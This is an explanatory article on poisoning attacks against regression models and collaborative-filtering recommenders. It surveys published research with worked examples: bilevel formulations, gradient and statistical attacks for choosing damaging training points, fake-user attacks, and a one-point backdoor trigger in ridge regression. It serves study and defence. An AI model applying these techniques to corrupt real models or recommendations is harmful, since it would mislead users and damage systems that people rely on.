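# Data Poisoning of Regression Models and Recommender Systems

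## Regression, recommendation and the poisoning threat

In a data poisoning attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker adds or alters training records so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Early research dealt mostly with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail. Regression models and recommender systems also learn from data that outsiders can sometimes tamper with. A regression model predicts a number, such as the risk on a loan, the price of a house or the right dose of a drug. A recommender system chooses which few of thousands of products, videos or news items a user will see.

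### Fitting a regression

A linear regression model predicts a response $y$, such as a flat's rent, from a list of features $x$, such as its floor area and age. The prediction is $w^\top x + b$, where $w$ contains a weight for each feature and $b$ is a constant. Fitting the model means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that predictions come close to the recorded responses. The difference between a recorded response and its prediction is called the residual. Fitting usually minimizes the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared residuals, so a residual ten times as large counts a hundred times as much.

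A model with many features can fit the accidents of its training sample and then predict badly on new cases. Practitioners therefore often add a penalty on large weights. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, by their own account the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, attacked four variants that differ only in this penalty. A single formula covers them all:

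$$\mathcal{L}(D,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w^\top x_i+b-y_i\right)^2+\lambda\left(\rho\,\|w\|_1+\frac{1-\rho}{2}\,\|w\|_2^2\right)$$

Here $D$ is the training set of $n$ points and $\theta$ stands for $w$ and $b$ together. The term $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_2^2$ is the sum of their squares, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=0$, the method is ordinary least squares. For positive $\lambda$, setting $\rho=0$ gives ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights, and $\rho=1$ gives LASSO, which pushes some weights to exactly zero, dropping those features from the model. Values of $\rho$ in between give the elastic net; Jagielski and colleagues used 0.5.

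### Recommending from a table

Many recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of others. The data form a table with a row for each user, a column for each item and a rating in each cell where a user has rated an item. Most cells are empty. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) uses two data sets in its experiments. One holds 100,000 ratings by 943 users of 1,682 films, which leaves about 94% of the table blank. The other, from Amazon's video service, is more than 99.9% blank. For each user, the recommender chooses $N$ items that the user has not yet rated and will probably like.

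Recommenders can fill in the blanks in the ratings table in several ways. Matrix factorisation, for example, models the whole table with a small number of hidden factors and uses them to predict the missing ratings. A graph-based recommender treats the table as a network in which users and items are nodes, and each rating is an edge between a user and an item, weighted by the score. Suppose Ana gave film A five stars, and Ben gave five stars to both film A and film C. A path then runs from Ana through film A to Ben and on to film C, so a recommender that scores items by how easily such paths reach them will suggest film C to Ana. The system that Fang and colleagues attacked scores items with a random walk that starts at the user and repeatedly jumps back to that user.

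An attacker who wants Ana to see film T can exploit the same mechanism. He opens an account, rates film A, and gives T the top score. A path now also runs from Ana through A and the new account to T. The account is called a fake user, T is the target item, and A is a filler item, one of the other items a fake user rates to look normal and connect with real users.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can spend

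The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur. Poisoning happens during training. Evasion happens once the model is in use, when an attacker changes the input but not the model, for example by altering a picture slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. A counterpart to evasion in recommender systems is profile pollution, where the attacker tampers with a real person's browsing history to change what the system shows them. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers did this on YouTube, Amazon and Google search. The method relied on forged web requests sent from the victim's browser, which made it hard to scale. Poisoning can affect many people at once because they all use the same corrupted model.

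An attacker may want the model to predict badly, which is an availability attack, or may want to change particular predictions, which is a targeted attack, or an integrity attack in Jagielski and colleagues' terms. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) links each goal to a likely attacker. A rival platform gains if every recommendation gets worse, while a seller gains if one product rises in the rankings or a competing one falls. Most research studies promotion, and Fang and colleagues treat demotion as a special case of it, because an attacker can lower an item's rank by promoting others above it.

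A white-box attacker knows the algorithm and its parameters, a grey-box attacker knows only the algorithm, and a black-box attacker knows neither. Papers use these terms differently. The "black-box" attacker of Jagielski and colleagues is grey-box by this definition, because it knows the learning algorithm and the features but lacks the training set and the fitted weights, and collects substitute data to estimate them. An attacker who cannot inspect the victim's model can train a surrogate model and design the false data against that.

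The budget limits how much false data the attacker can insert. In regression, it is a number $p$ of poisoning points, and the attacker can give them any features and responses within the range of the genuine data. If there are $n$ clean points, the poisoning rate is $p/(n+p)$, the attacker's share of the training set. Some papers instead quote the poisoning ratio $p/n$, which is always larger. For example, 25 false points among 100 clean ones give a ratio of 0.25 but a rate of 20%. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work seldom went above a rate of 20%, on the grounds that real attackers control only a small part of the data and that beyond some rate nobody could expect to learn an accurate model.

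For recommenders, the budget is the number $m$ of fake users, usually expressed as an attack size, which is the percentage of fake users relative to normal ones. On the film data, an attack size of 1% is about nine accounts. Each fake user may also rate only a limited number of filler items, because real people rate few things and an account with thousands of ratings would stand out. Running accounts also takes resources. Fang and colleagues cite a finding that half of an attacker's hijacked computers maintained fewer than ten fake social network accounts each, and explain that attackers spread accounts thinly to avoid detection by IP address.

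Damage to a regression model is measured by the rise in its MSE on test data that the attacker has not touched, compared with the same model trained on clean data. When responses lie between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the range. Because MSE is an average, it can hide severe harm to a few people. The measure for a promoted item is the hit ratio, HR@N, the share of normal users whose $N$ recommended items include the target item. Before any attack, randomly chosen items in the Amazon data had an average HR@10 of 0.0019, or roughly ten of 5,073 users. A hit means only that the item appeared in a user's list, not that the user clicked on it or bought it.

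### One problem with two levels

The attacker has to choose the false data before the victim trains, yet can judge the choice only by the model that results. This makes the task a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another one inside it. With $D$ for the clean data and $D_p$ for the poison, it reads:

$$\max_{D_p}\; W(\theta^*)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}(D\cup D_p,\,\theta)$$

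In the inner problem, on the right, the victim trains as usual on the whole data set and obtains parameters $\theta^*$. In the outer problem, the attacker searches all the false data allowed by the budget for the set that maximizes $W$, the measure of success. Jagielski and colleagues state the problem in this form for regression, and Wang and colleagues for recommenders.

| | Regression | Recommender |
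|---|---|---|
| False data | $p$ points, each with features and a response | $m$ fake users, each rating the target item and a few filler items |
| Victim's step | Minimise penalised squared error on clean and false points together | Compute recommendations from the table with the fake rows included |
| Attacker's measure | MSE on clean data, or error on chosen points | Hit ratio of the target item |

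The bilevel formulation does not quite fit the random-walk recommender, which has no weights to train. Its inner step is a calculation on the graph, not a minimisation. Fang and colleagues therefore write only the outer maximisation and let the recommender produce the hit ratio. They say this formulation applies to poisoning any recommender. The attacker faces the same situation in both versions, because every change to the false data changes what the victim computes.

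That dependence also makes the problem hard. Testing every possible set of false points would require retraining the model for each set, so attacks on regression generally follow a gradient, which estimates how a small shift in one false point would change the damage. For recommenders, Fang and colleagues describe the exact problem as computationally intractable, partly because ratings must be whole numbers, and they solve it approximately.

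Image classification, the most familiar setting for attacks on machine learning, differs from both cases. An image's label comes from a fixed list. In the classification attacks that Jagielski and colleagues started from, the attacker assigns each false point a label and then adjusts only its features. A regression response is continuous, so the attacker can adjust it too. Jagielski and colleagues found that optimising features and response together made the attack significantly stronger. Unlike a misclassified image, which counts as a single mistake, regression errors also vary in size, so a predicted dose can be slightly or dangerously wrong.

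Recommenders differ mainly in how easily an attacker can access the training data. The data record what account holders do, and on most services anyone can open an account. Some systems that recommend items often viewed together also count visits from unregistered people, so an attacker does not need an account. The attacker can often see the existing data as well; Fang and colleagues regard the rating table as usually public.

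### Manipulation outside the laboratory

Regulators have recently documented the commercial trade in fake ratings. On 30 September 2026, Singapore's competition authority announced action against the operator of two websites that had supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses, 45 of which admitted buying them. According to The Straits Times' *Competition watchdog takes action against fake review provider*, the operator recruited people on Telegram to post the reviews and used generative AI to vary the writing style. Customers could also use a calculator that showed how many five-star reviews they needed to reach a desired Google rating.

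The calculator suggests that customers were buying a better displayed average, meant for the people who read it. A business with 50 reviews averaging 3.8 stars needs 70 new five-star reviews to reach 4.5, and anyone can calculate that without knowing how a recommender works.

Other recent cases are similar. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a proposed settlement in April 2026 with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement sold as a growth aid for children. The National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists among the allegations fake reviews by employees and fake social media profiles that praised the product. The FTC's rule on reviews also bans trade in fake followers and views, according to JD Supra's *Early Reviews Are In*. In Britain, Google committed to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in 2025 to put warnings on the profiles of businesses that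 use fake reviews to raise their ratings. The CMA opened five more investigations into reviews and ratings in March 2026, but had not yet reached conclusions when Reuters published *UK regulator investigates five companies for fake reviews and misleading ratings* (2026).

A fake rating that misleads shoppers can also enter a recommender's training data. But the allegations and findings in these cases concern deceived customers, and they do not establish that any trained model changed its output.

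The closest public case to an attack on a recommender is the 2024 Romanian presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, won the first round on 24 November after his visibility on TikTok surged, and the Constitutional Court annulled the result in December. Experts at VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, examined the campaign and wrote that the surge "seems to have been achieved" through coordinated manipulation of the recommendation algorithm, using mass-published videos and comments with chosen hashtags (quoted in Romania Insider, *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections*). TikTok later reported that a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, had posted comments on a large scale to promote Georgescu and a political party (Romania Insider, *European Commission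 still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections*, 2026).

There is good evidence that the fake accounts existed, but much less evidence of how they affected the algorithm. The investigative outlet VSquare pointed out that neither the court's decision nor the secret services' report addressed that effect. The European Commission opened an inquiry in December 2024 in which TikTok's recommender systems are a central issue. Almost two years later, the Romanian newspaper Gândul reported in *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* that the inquiry was still under way.

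Even if the fake comments did boost the videos, they would count as poisoning only if they entered TikTok's training data and changed what its models learned. A platform can also feed engagement counts directly into its ranking when it serves a video, in which case the comments would have been false inputs to an unchanged model. Telling the two apart would require the platform's logs and a comparison with a model trained without the fake accounts, and no such comparison appears to be public.

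No publicly documented case appears to exist of an attacker poisoning a deployed regression model. NIST lists linear regression among the models for which researchers "have proposed" availability attacks, and Jagielski and colleagues measured damage only to models they had trained themselves. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because attacks on regression models are hard for outsiders to detect. A shopper can notice a suspicious review and a journalist can count hashtags, but an outsider rarely sees the training data or errors of a model that sets insurance premiums, and its owner has little reason to publish an incident.

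## Why a few false points can move a fitted regression

For ordinary least squares, a short calculation gives the exact effect of one added point without refitting the model. It shows which false points do the most damage and why limiting their values helps.

### The effect of one added point

Let $X$ be the matrix with one row of features for each clean point, and $y$ the list of their responses. To avoid carrying the constant $b$ separately, give every point an extra feature that always equals 1, and let $\beta$ hold $b$ and the weights together. The clean fit $\beta_0$ solves $X^\top X\beta_0=X^\top y$. A false point with features $x$ and response $y_p$ adds a term to each side, so the new fit $\beta$ solves

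$$(X^\top X+xx^\top)\,\beta=X^\top y+x\,y_p$$

Subtracting $(X^\top X+xx^\top)\beta_0$ from both sides leaves $(X^\top X+xx^\top)(\beta-\beta_0)=x\,r$, where $r=y_p-x^\top\beta_0$ is the false point's residual against the clean model. The solution is

$$\beta-\beta_0=\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x\,r}{1+h},\qquad h=x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x$$

which the reader can check by multiplying back. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, reach the same formula through a standard identity for matrix inverses.

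The quantity $h$ is the point's leverage. It measures how unusual the point's features are compared with those of the clean data, and it doesn't depend on the response. Textbooks usually include the point itself in the data when they compute leverage, which gives $h/(1+h)$, a number between 0 and 1, instead of $h$. Adding the false point moves the prediction at its location by $r\,h/(1+h)$, which closes a fraction $h/(1+h)$ of the gap between the old prediction and the false response.

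Suppose a regression has one feature, with four clean points at $(0,\,0.2)$ and four at $(1,\,0.8)$. The fitted line passes through both groups with a slope of 0.6. An attacker adds one point at $(1,\,0)$. Relative to the clean fit, its residual is $-0.8$ and its leverage is 0.25, so the line moves a fifth of the way toward it. The prediction at $x=1$ falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and the slope falls to 0.44. A second false point at the same place lowers the prediction to 0.533 and the slope to 0.333.

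The second false point moves the line less than the first, because the gap is now smaller and there are more data at $x=1$. The MSE on the clean points still grows faster than the number of false points, because it squares the error. It rises from zero to 0.013 with one false point and to 0.036 with two.

### What a fixed range limits

The shift is proportional to the residual in the formula, so doubling the residual doubles the shift, and least squares sets no limit on this. This happens because the slope of the squared error is proportional to the residual, so a point has more influence on the fit the further it is from the line. If the attacker had been free to record a response of $-100$, one point would have moved the prediction at $x=1$ to about $-19$.

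| False data added to the eight clean points | Slope | Prediction at $x=0$ | Prediction at $x=1$ | MSE on the clean points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0 |
| One point at (1, 0) | 0.440 | 0.200 | 0.640 | 0.013 |
| Two points at (1, 0) | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 | 0.036 |
| One point at (0.5, 0) | 0.600 | 0.144 | 0.744 | 0.003 |
| One point at (10, 0) | −0.037 | 0.502 | 0.465 | 0.102 |
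| One point at (1, −100) | −19.56 | 0.200 | −19.36 | 203 |

Requiring every response to lie between 0 and 1 excludes the last row. The residual at $x=1$ is then at most 0.8 in absolute value, so one false point can lower the prediction there by at most 0.16.

The features need a limit too. The point at $(10,\,0)$ has an ordinary response, but it lies so far from the other data that its leverage is about 45, and it flattens the line almost completely. Its residual after fitting is only 0.13 in size, while every clean point now misses by 0.30 or more, which is a problem for defences that discard badly fitting points. Moving the false point further out does little more, because the line settles at a flat 0.5 when the response is held at 0, so the damage can grow without limit only if the response can too.

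With both limits in place, an attacker must control a substantial share of the data to move the prediction much. Two false points among eight clean ones lower the prediction at $x=1$ to 0.533, as do 2,000 among 8,000, because the poisoning rate is 20% in both cases. A single false point among 8,000 clean ones moves it by 0.0002.

Jagielski and colleagues hold their attacker to limits of this kind, yet in one case study their optimised attacks changed most patients' predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Ranges leave so much room partly because each applies to only one feature. A flat with the smallest floor area and the most bedrooms in the data passes every range check, yet no real flat resembles it, so it has high leverage. The more features a model has, the more of these unrealistic combinations are possible.

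Li and colleagues limit the attacker differently, by capping the length of the whole false point, features and response together. Their attacker sees all the data and wants to change one chosen weight, for instance by shrinking it until an analyst dismisses the feature as irrelevant, or by reversing its sign. The one-point formula gives the victim's new fit directly, which removes the inner half of the bilevel problem. The attacker then has to minimise a ratio of two quadratic expressions, and Li and colleagues prove that a single eigenvector of a known matrix yields the best point. Exact answers of this kind are rare in poisoning research, and this one depends on there being only one false point and no penalty on the weights.

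### What regularisation changes

Ridge regression replaces $X^\top X$ in the formula by $X^\top X+\kappa I$, where $\kappa=n\lambda/2$ in the notation used earlier and the constant $b$ usually goes unpenalised. (Treating $\kappa$ as fixed ignores the small change in $n$ when a point arrives.) The effect is easiest to see for a feature that is uncorrelated with the others. Let $s$ be the sum of its squared deviations from its mean over the clean data. A false point at a distance $t$ from that mean changes the feature's weight by roughly

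$$\frac{t\,r}{s+\kappa+t^2}$$

If the feature hardly varies in the clean data, $s$ is small and the penalty greatly reduces the change in the weight. With $s=1$, $t=0.5$ and $r=0.8$, the weight changes by 0.32 without a penalty and by 0.036 with $\kappa=10$. If the feature varies a lot, say $s=1{,}000$, the change is about 0.0004 either way. The penalty thus protects the weights that the clean data determine poorly. However, it does not cap the residual, so the change is still proportional to $r$, and the penalty has little effect when $t$ is large enough.

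A penalty reduces the effect of a false point, but it can also make the clean fit less accurate. In the eight-point example with $\kappa=1$, the clean fit predicts 0.70 at $x=1$, where the true value is 0.80. Adding the false point at $(1,\,0)$ lowers that prediction by 0.12, to 0.58. Without a penalty, the same point lowers the prediction by 0.16, to 0.64. The penalised prediction therefore moves less but ends up further from the true value.

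The right penalty strength therefore depends on the amount of poison, which the victim does not know. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) examined this choice for logistic regression (a classifier, despite its name) and small neural networks. Each model learned to distinguish two kinds of image, such as handwritten 0s and 8s. A white-box attacker replaced up to 35% of the 5,000 training images.

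In the logistic regression experiments, error rose steeply with the amount of poison when the model had no penalty or one whose strength was tuned beforehand on clean data. A very strong fixed penalty kept the rise moderate, but the model underfitted when there was no attack. The best results came from tuning the strength against 500 or 1,000 trusted examples during the attack. That model did about as well as an unpenalised one on clean data and about as well as the heavily penalised one under strong attack. The tuned strength increased with the amount of poison and then levelled off, which limited how much it could compensate.

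Carnerero-Cano and colleagues concluded that earlier studies were too pessimistic about regularisation because they had kept the penalty fixed. Their remedy depends on the trusted examples. Ordinary cross-validation would not work, because it tests the model on held-out parts of the training set, which also contain poison. A larger trusted set was not always better, since the attacker in these tests could see it and optimise against it.

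These results may not carry over to numeric regression. A classifier's label can only be right or wrong, and the logistic loss grows roughly in proportion to the size of an error, while squared error grows with its square. Caution is also warranted because later work on linear regression shows that an attacker who knows the penalty can compensate for it.

### A hidden behaviour from one false point

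A false point with high leverage can also change some predictions while leaving ordinary ones unchanged. Suppose the eight clean records have an extra yes/no field, coded 1 or 0, that is 0 in all eight. The attacker adds one record with $x=1$, the field set to 1 and a response of 0. Least squares now fits all nine records perfectly by keeping the constant at 0.2 and the slope at 0.6 and giving the new field a weight of $-0.8$. Predictions for normal records do not change, but anyone who sets the field to 1 lowers the prediction by 0.8.

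A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular change, called the trigger. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that one false point can plant a backdoor in a ridge-type regression even if the attacker has seen none of the clean records. They note that earlier proofs for a single point assumed an attacker who knew the whole training set or its exact distribution.

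The attacker picks a random direction in feature space and places one false point far out along it, at length $\ell$, with response $B$, the largest output the model gives. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the same point to an input. Because the model is linear (and in the theorem has no constant term), its output changes by exactly $\alpha$ times its prediction for the false point, so the right $\alpha$ brings the output to $B$.

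The proof needs the false point to be long enough that no model which fits it badly can minimise the training loss. A sufficient length is

$$\ell>q+\sqrt{q^2+\frac{B-\varphi}{C\varphi}}\,,\qquad q=\frac{n\,\tau\,R\,B}{\varphi}$$

where $R$ is the greatest length of any clean feature vector and $n$ the number of clean points. $C$ is the weight on the squared errors relative to the penalty, so a small $C$ means strong regularisation. The trained model then predicts at least $B-\varphi$ for the false point. The last quantity, $\tau$, limits how closely the random direction lines up with any clean point. With many features it is probably small, since a random direction is then nearly perpendicular to most others, and this is why the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

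The attacker must know $R$, $n$, $B$, $C$ and the learning algorithm, and must be able to query the poisoned model to set $\alpha$ exactly. This is therefore a grey-box attack with query access. The attacker must also be able to change the inputs that the model later receives. An attacker who only wants to raise the error everywhere does not need this ability.

For $n=2{,}000$, $B=R=C=1$, $\varphi=0.1$ and $\tau=0.1$, the guaranteed length is about 4,000 times the length of the longest clean point. The trigger has to be of similar size. Any linear model may give an extreme output for an input that large, but poisoning lets the attacker choose the output.

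The result is stronger when the clean data do not use some direction, as with the yes/no field. Then $\tau$ is effectively zero, $n$ drops out of the formula, and the required length is $\sqrt{(B-\varphi)/(C\varphi)}$, or 3 for the values above. A penalty a hundred times as strong raises this length only to 30. But the attacker needs to know of such a direction.

In this case Peinemann and colleagues also prove that an optimal poisoned model gives the same predictions on clean inputs as a model trained without the false point. They checked this by adding an always-zero feature to real data and comparing 100 test predictions, which matched to two decimal places.

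Their guarantee is much weaker for directions that the clean data do use. It bounds the poisoned model's error on clean data by $1/(1-1/n)$ times the same model's error on a mixture that is almost entirely clean data. Any model satisfies this bound, including the line ruined by the point at $(10,\,0)$. Experiments provide better evidence. Peinemann and colleagues attacked ridge regressions on two data sets of about 2,000 training records, one predicting motor impairment in Parkinson's patients from voice recordings and the other predicting the age of abalone from body measurements. One false point planted the backdoor in both. They report no significant increase in ordinary error, though it rose modestly in some cases. Attackers without query access, who had to guess $\alpha$ from the recorded responses, hit the target output less accurately, but the gap narrowed as the false point grew longer.

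The false points in these tests were much shorter than the theory requires. On the Parkinson's data, the false point was no longer than the longest clean record. A check on overall length would have missed it, but a range check on each feature might have caught it, because a point placed in a random direction can have values that no real record has, such as a negative age.

A single poisoned point is not always enough to create a backdoor. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), the success rate of a backdoor in a linear regression trained to recognise handwritten digits rose slowly as the share of poisoned images grew. A plausible explanation is that when the trigger's size is fixed, the attacker can increase its effect on the fit only by poisoning more images. Peinemann and colleagues instead let the attacker increase the magnitude of the single point, but they leave open whether screening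 for outliers would catch it.

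## Computing the most damaging training points

The formula for one added point gives the damage from a false point the attacker has already chosen. Choosing a hundred points to insert is harder, because each point changes how much damage the others do. Gradient attacks improve the false points one at a time. The attacker shifts a point in the direction that increases the damage fastest, retrains the model, and moves on to the next point.

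### Forerunners

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, wrote the attack as a bilevel problem and showed how to remove the inner problem, which is the victim's training. Their method needs the training problem to be convex, so that it has no local minimum worse than the best fit. A model is then optimal exactly when it satisfies a set of equations called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. For least squares, these conditions require only that the slope of the training loss be zero. The attacker can replace the inner problem with these equations and use them to calculate how the fitted model changes when the data change.

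In Mei and Zhu's regression example, the attacker tries to hide a warming trend. The data give the number of frozen days on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin for each year from 1900 to 2000, and the fitted line falls by 0.1 days a year. The attacker wants to change the recorded days as little as possible, and the best attack depends on how the changes are measured. If the attacker minimizes the sum of the squared changes, the attack spreads over the whole record. For a slope of exactly −0.1, Mei and Zhu's formula gives an attack that removes up to five days from the early years and adds up to five to the late ones. If the attacker instead minimizes the sum of the absolute changes, the attack alters a single year, by about 170 days for the same slope, which even a crude range check would probably catch.

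In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2018, first presented at a conference in 2015), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues attacked LASSO, ridge and the elastic net as methods for choosing a malware detector's features. They made LASSO's choices almost random by adding poisoned samples that formed less than 5% of the training data. This type of attack flips each poisoned sample's label at the start, then adjusts only its features.

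### The gradient for regression

Jagielski and colleagues adapted this attack to numeric responses. They scale all features and responses to lie between 0 and 1, copy randomly chosen training records and replace the responses. "Inverse flipping" replaces a response $y$ by $1-y$. "Boundary flipping" rounds $1-y$ to 0 or 1. They tried many ways of choosing the starting features and found none significantly better than a random choice.

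The next step is the gradient. With $\beta$ and the constant feature defined as before, the slope of the loss is zero once the victim has fitted least squares to the clean and false points:

$$\sum_i x_i\,(x_i^\top\beta-y_i)=0$$

The sum covers both kinds of point. Now the attacker shifts one false point $(x_c,y_c)$ slightly and the victim retrains. The sum must come back to zero, so the change in $\beta$ has to cancel the effect of the shift. With $A=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, this gives

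$$A\,d\beta=x_c\,dy_c-(x_c^\top\beta-y_c)\,dx_c-x_c\,(\beta^\top dx_c)$$

Solving for $d\beta$ shows how the trained model would change after any small shift of the point, without retraining it for each shift. For ridge regression, the only difference is that the penalty is added to $A$. The method is more approximate for LASSO, which sets many weights to exactly zero. A small change in the data usually leaves those weights at zero, but the formula that Jagielski and colleagues use lets every weight change.

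The attacker also needs to know how the damage depends on the model. If $W$ is the MSE on the $n$ clean training points, its slope with respect to $\beta$ is $\frac{2}{n}X^\top X(\beta-\beta_0)$, where $\beta_0$ is the clean fit. Combining the two steps produces the matrix $A^{-1}X^\top X$. In an appendix, Jagielski and colleagues treat $A$ and $X^\top X$ as equal, which is reasonable if the false points are few, and the gradient becomes easy to read:

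$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial y_c}\approx\frac{2}{n}\,(f-f_0),\qquad \nabla_{x_c}W\approx\frac{2}{n}\Big[(f_0-f)\,w+(f-y_c)\,(w_0-w)\Big]$$

Here $f$ and $f_0$ are the predictions of the poisoned and the clean model at the false point, and $w$ and $w_0$ are their weights. With a single false point and no penalty, the approximation overstates the gradient by a factor of exactly $1+h$, where $h$ is the point's leverage, and leaves its direction unchanged.

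A false point with a response well below the line pulls the prediction down, so $f$ is less than $f_0$, and the first formula lowers the response further. Two terms together move the features. The term $(f_0-f)\,w$ moves the point to where the model predicts higher values, so its low response fits even worse. The term $(f-y_c)(w_0-w)$ raises the features whose weights have fallen, which makes those weights fall further.

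Jagielski and colleagues also give a shorter version of the feature gradient, $\frac{2}{n}(f-f_0)(w_0-2w)$, which replaces $f-y_c$ in the second term with $f-f_0$. This is correct only if the false response lies on the original line or the weights have not changed. A single false point pulls the prediction part of the way from $f_0$ toward $y_c$, so $f-f_0$ and $f-y_c$ have opposite signs, and the shorter version gives the second term the wrong sign. In the eight-point example, with a false point at $(1,\,0)$, the longer expression gives 0.043 and the shorter one 0.011. Their algorithm uses the full matrix equations, so the error should affect only the explanation, not the experiments.

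After computing the gradient, the attacker moves the false point along it. The step size shrinks by a quarter whenever a step fails to increase the damage. If a step takes a feature or response outside the range from 0 to 1, the attacker projects the value back to the nearest limit. The attacker then retrains the model and moves on to the next false point, cycling through them all until a full round changes the damage by less than 0.00001.

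The eight-point example also shows why it helps to adjust the response as well as the features. If the attacker copies the clean record $(1,\,0.8)$, inverse flipping turns it into $(1,\,0.2)$. The gradient then points toward a larger $x$ and a smaller $y$, but $x$ is already at its limit. An attack that adjusts only the features therefore cannot move the point, and the MSE on the clean points stays at 0.007. An attack that also adjusts the response moves the point to $(1,\,0)$, where boundary flipping would have started, and raises the MSE to 0.013.

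### What the gradient attack achieved

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attacks on data sets of warfarin doses, interest rates on Lending Club loans, and house prices. They used 1,400 records from each, split equally into training, validation and test sets. They varied the poisoning rate from 4% to 20% in steps of four percentage points and averaged each result over five runs. In the main tests, the attacker was white-box and knew both the training data and the model.

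The baseline was the adapted older attack, which starts from inverse flipping, adjusts only the features, and measures damage on the clean training data. The new variants could use boundary flipping, adjust the response too, or measure damage on a separate validation set. The published test errors for LASSO follow (a dash marks a combination without a published figure).

| Starting responses | What the attack adjusts | Where it measures damage | House prices, 12% | House prices, 20% | Loans, 12% | Loans, 20% |
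|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse flip (baseline) | Features | Training data | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Boundary flip | Features | Training data | 0.080 | 0.172 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| Inverse flip | Features and response | Training data | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| Boundary flip | Features and response | Training data | 0.080 | 0.172 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| Inverse flip | Features and response | Validation data | 0.369 | 0.369 | – | – |
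| Boundary flip | Features and response | Validation data | – | – | 0.030 | 0.038 |

On house prices at a 20% poisoning rate, the best attack reached an MSE of 0.369, almost seven times the baseline's 0.054. The attack had already reached this MSE at a 12% rate, and adding more poison did not increase it. An MSE of 0.369 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that predicted 0.5 for every house would have an MSE of at most 0.25.

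Poisoning damaged the loan model much less. Its error was already high without poisoning, because interest rates in these data do not depend linearly on the features. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that poison does more damage when the clean data lie close to a line, because the false points can then lie further from them. Their largest reported increase, to 155.7 times the clean model's MSE, is therefore a poor guide to how much an attack would damage a model that already fits badly.

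These LASSO results only partly support Jagielski and colleagues, who give much of the credit to optimising features and response jointly. After boundary flipping, adjusting the response as well made almost no difference, presumably because the responses were already at their limits. The large jump on house prices came with the change of objective. Starting from inverse flipping, with both features and response free, the attack reached 0.052 when it measured damage on training data and 0.369 when it used validation data. Freeing the response without changing the objective had added nothing. The table has no row that combines validation data with features alone, so it is unclear whether the jump also required a free response. The objective probably matters so much because the house model has 275 features and fewer than 500 clean training records. Such a model can still fit its own training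 data fairly well while failing on new houses, and the attacker can detect that failure only with a validation set.

The starting point also made a large difference. When the attack optimized both features and response and measured damage on training data, it reached 0.172 starting from boundary flipping but only 0.052 starting from inverse flipping. A search that reliably found the most damaging points would have done the same damage from either start. Gradient ascent finds a local maximum at best, so its results are a lower bound on the damage an attacker with the same budget could do.

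The best combination also varied by model and data set. For ridge regression on the loan data, it adjusted only the features. Jagielski and colleagues call the best combination in each case OptP. An attacker who wanted similar results would have to run several variants and compare them.

### StatP

Retraining after every move makes OptP slow. On house prices, it took 337 seconds for ridge and 408 seconds for LASSO on 32-core machines. This is fast enough for 1,400 records, but the running time would become an obstacle with many more features or false points. Jagielski and colleagues therefore designed a faster attack, StatP, based on the observation that the most damaging points tend to end up near the corners of the allowed range.

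StatP estimates the mean of each feature and the covariances between features. It draws random points from a normal distribution with those means and covariances and rounds every feature to 0 or 1. It then queries the victim's model for a prediction at each point and sets the false response to whichever of 0 and 1 does more damage, normally the one further from the prediction. StatP does not compute gradients or retrain the model. The attacker needs the summary statistics and the ability to query the model, but not the learning algorithm, its parameters or the training records, so this is a black-box attack.

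Generating the points took about a tenth of a second for house prices and a hundredth of a second for loans. OptP usually did more damage than StatP, but the two did similar damage for ridge on the health and loan data, and StatP beat OptP by 11% for LASSO on loans. In a further test, on classifying PDF files as malicious or benign, StatP beat both gradient attacks by 40% under ridge. Jagielski and colleagues believe this is because the damage under ridge is greatest at the corners, where StatP puts its points directly.

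Others have found similar shortcuts for simple models. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, argue that an attacker can avoid the slow bilevel computation when the target is a linear classifier. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (2020) covers databases that use a regression to predict where a key sits in a sorted list. Because the regression has only one feature, the key itself, the attacker can find the most damaging single false key in one pass over the genuine keys, without computing gradients.

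### Attacking without the victim's data

Most attackers would not have the victim's training records, so Jagielski and colleagues also computed false points on a substitute training set and inserted them into the real one. The ratios below compare the resulting MSE with that of an attack computed on the real training set.

| Data set | Attack | LASSO | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | OptP | 1.09 | 1.30 |
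| Health | StatP | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Loans | OptP | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Loans | StatP | 1.11 | 0.99 |
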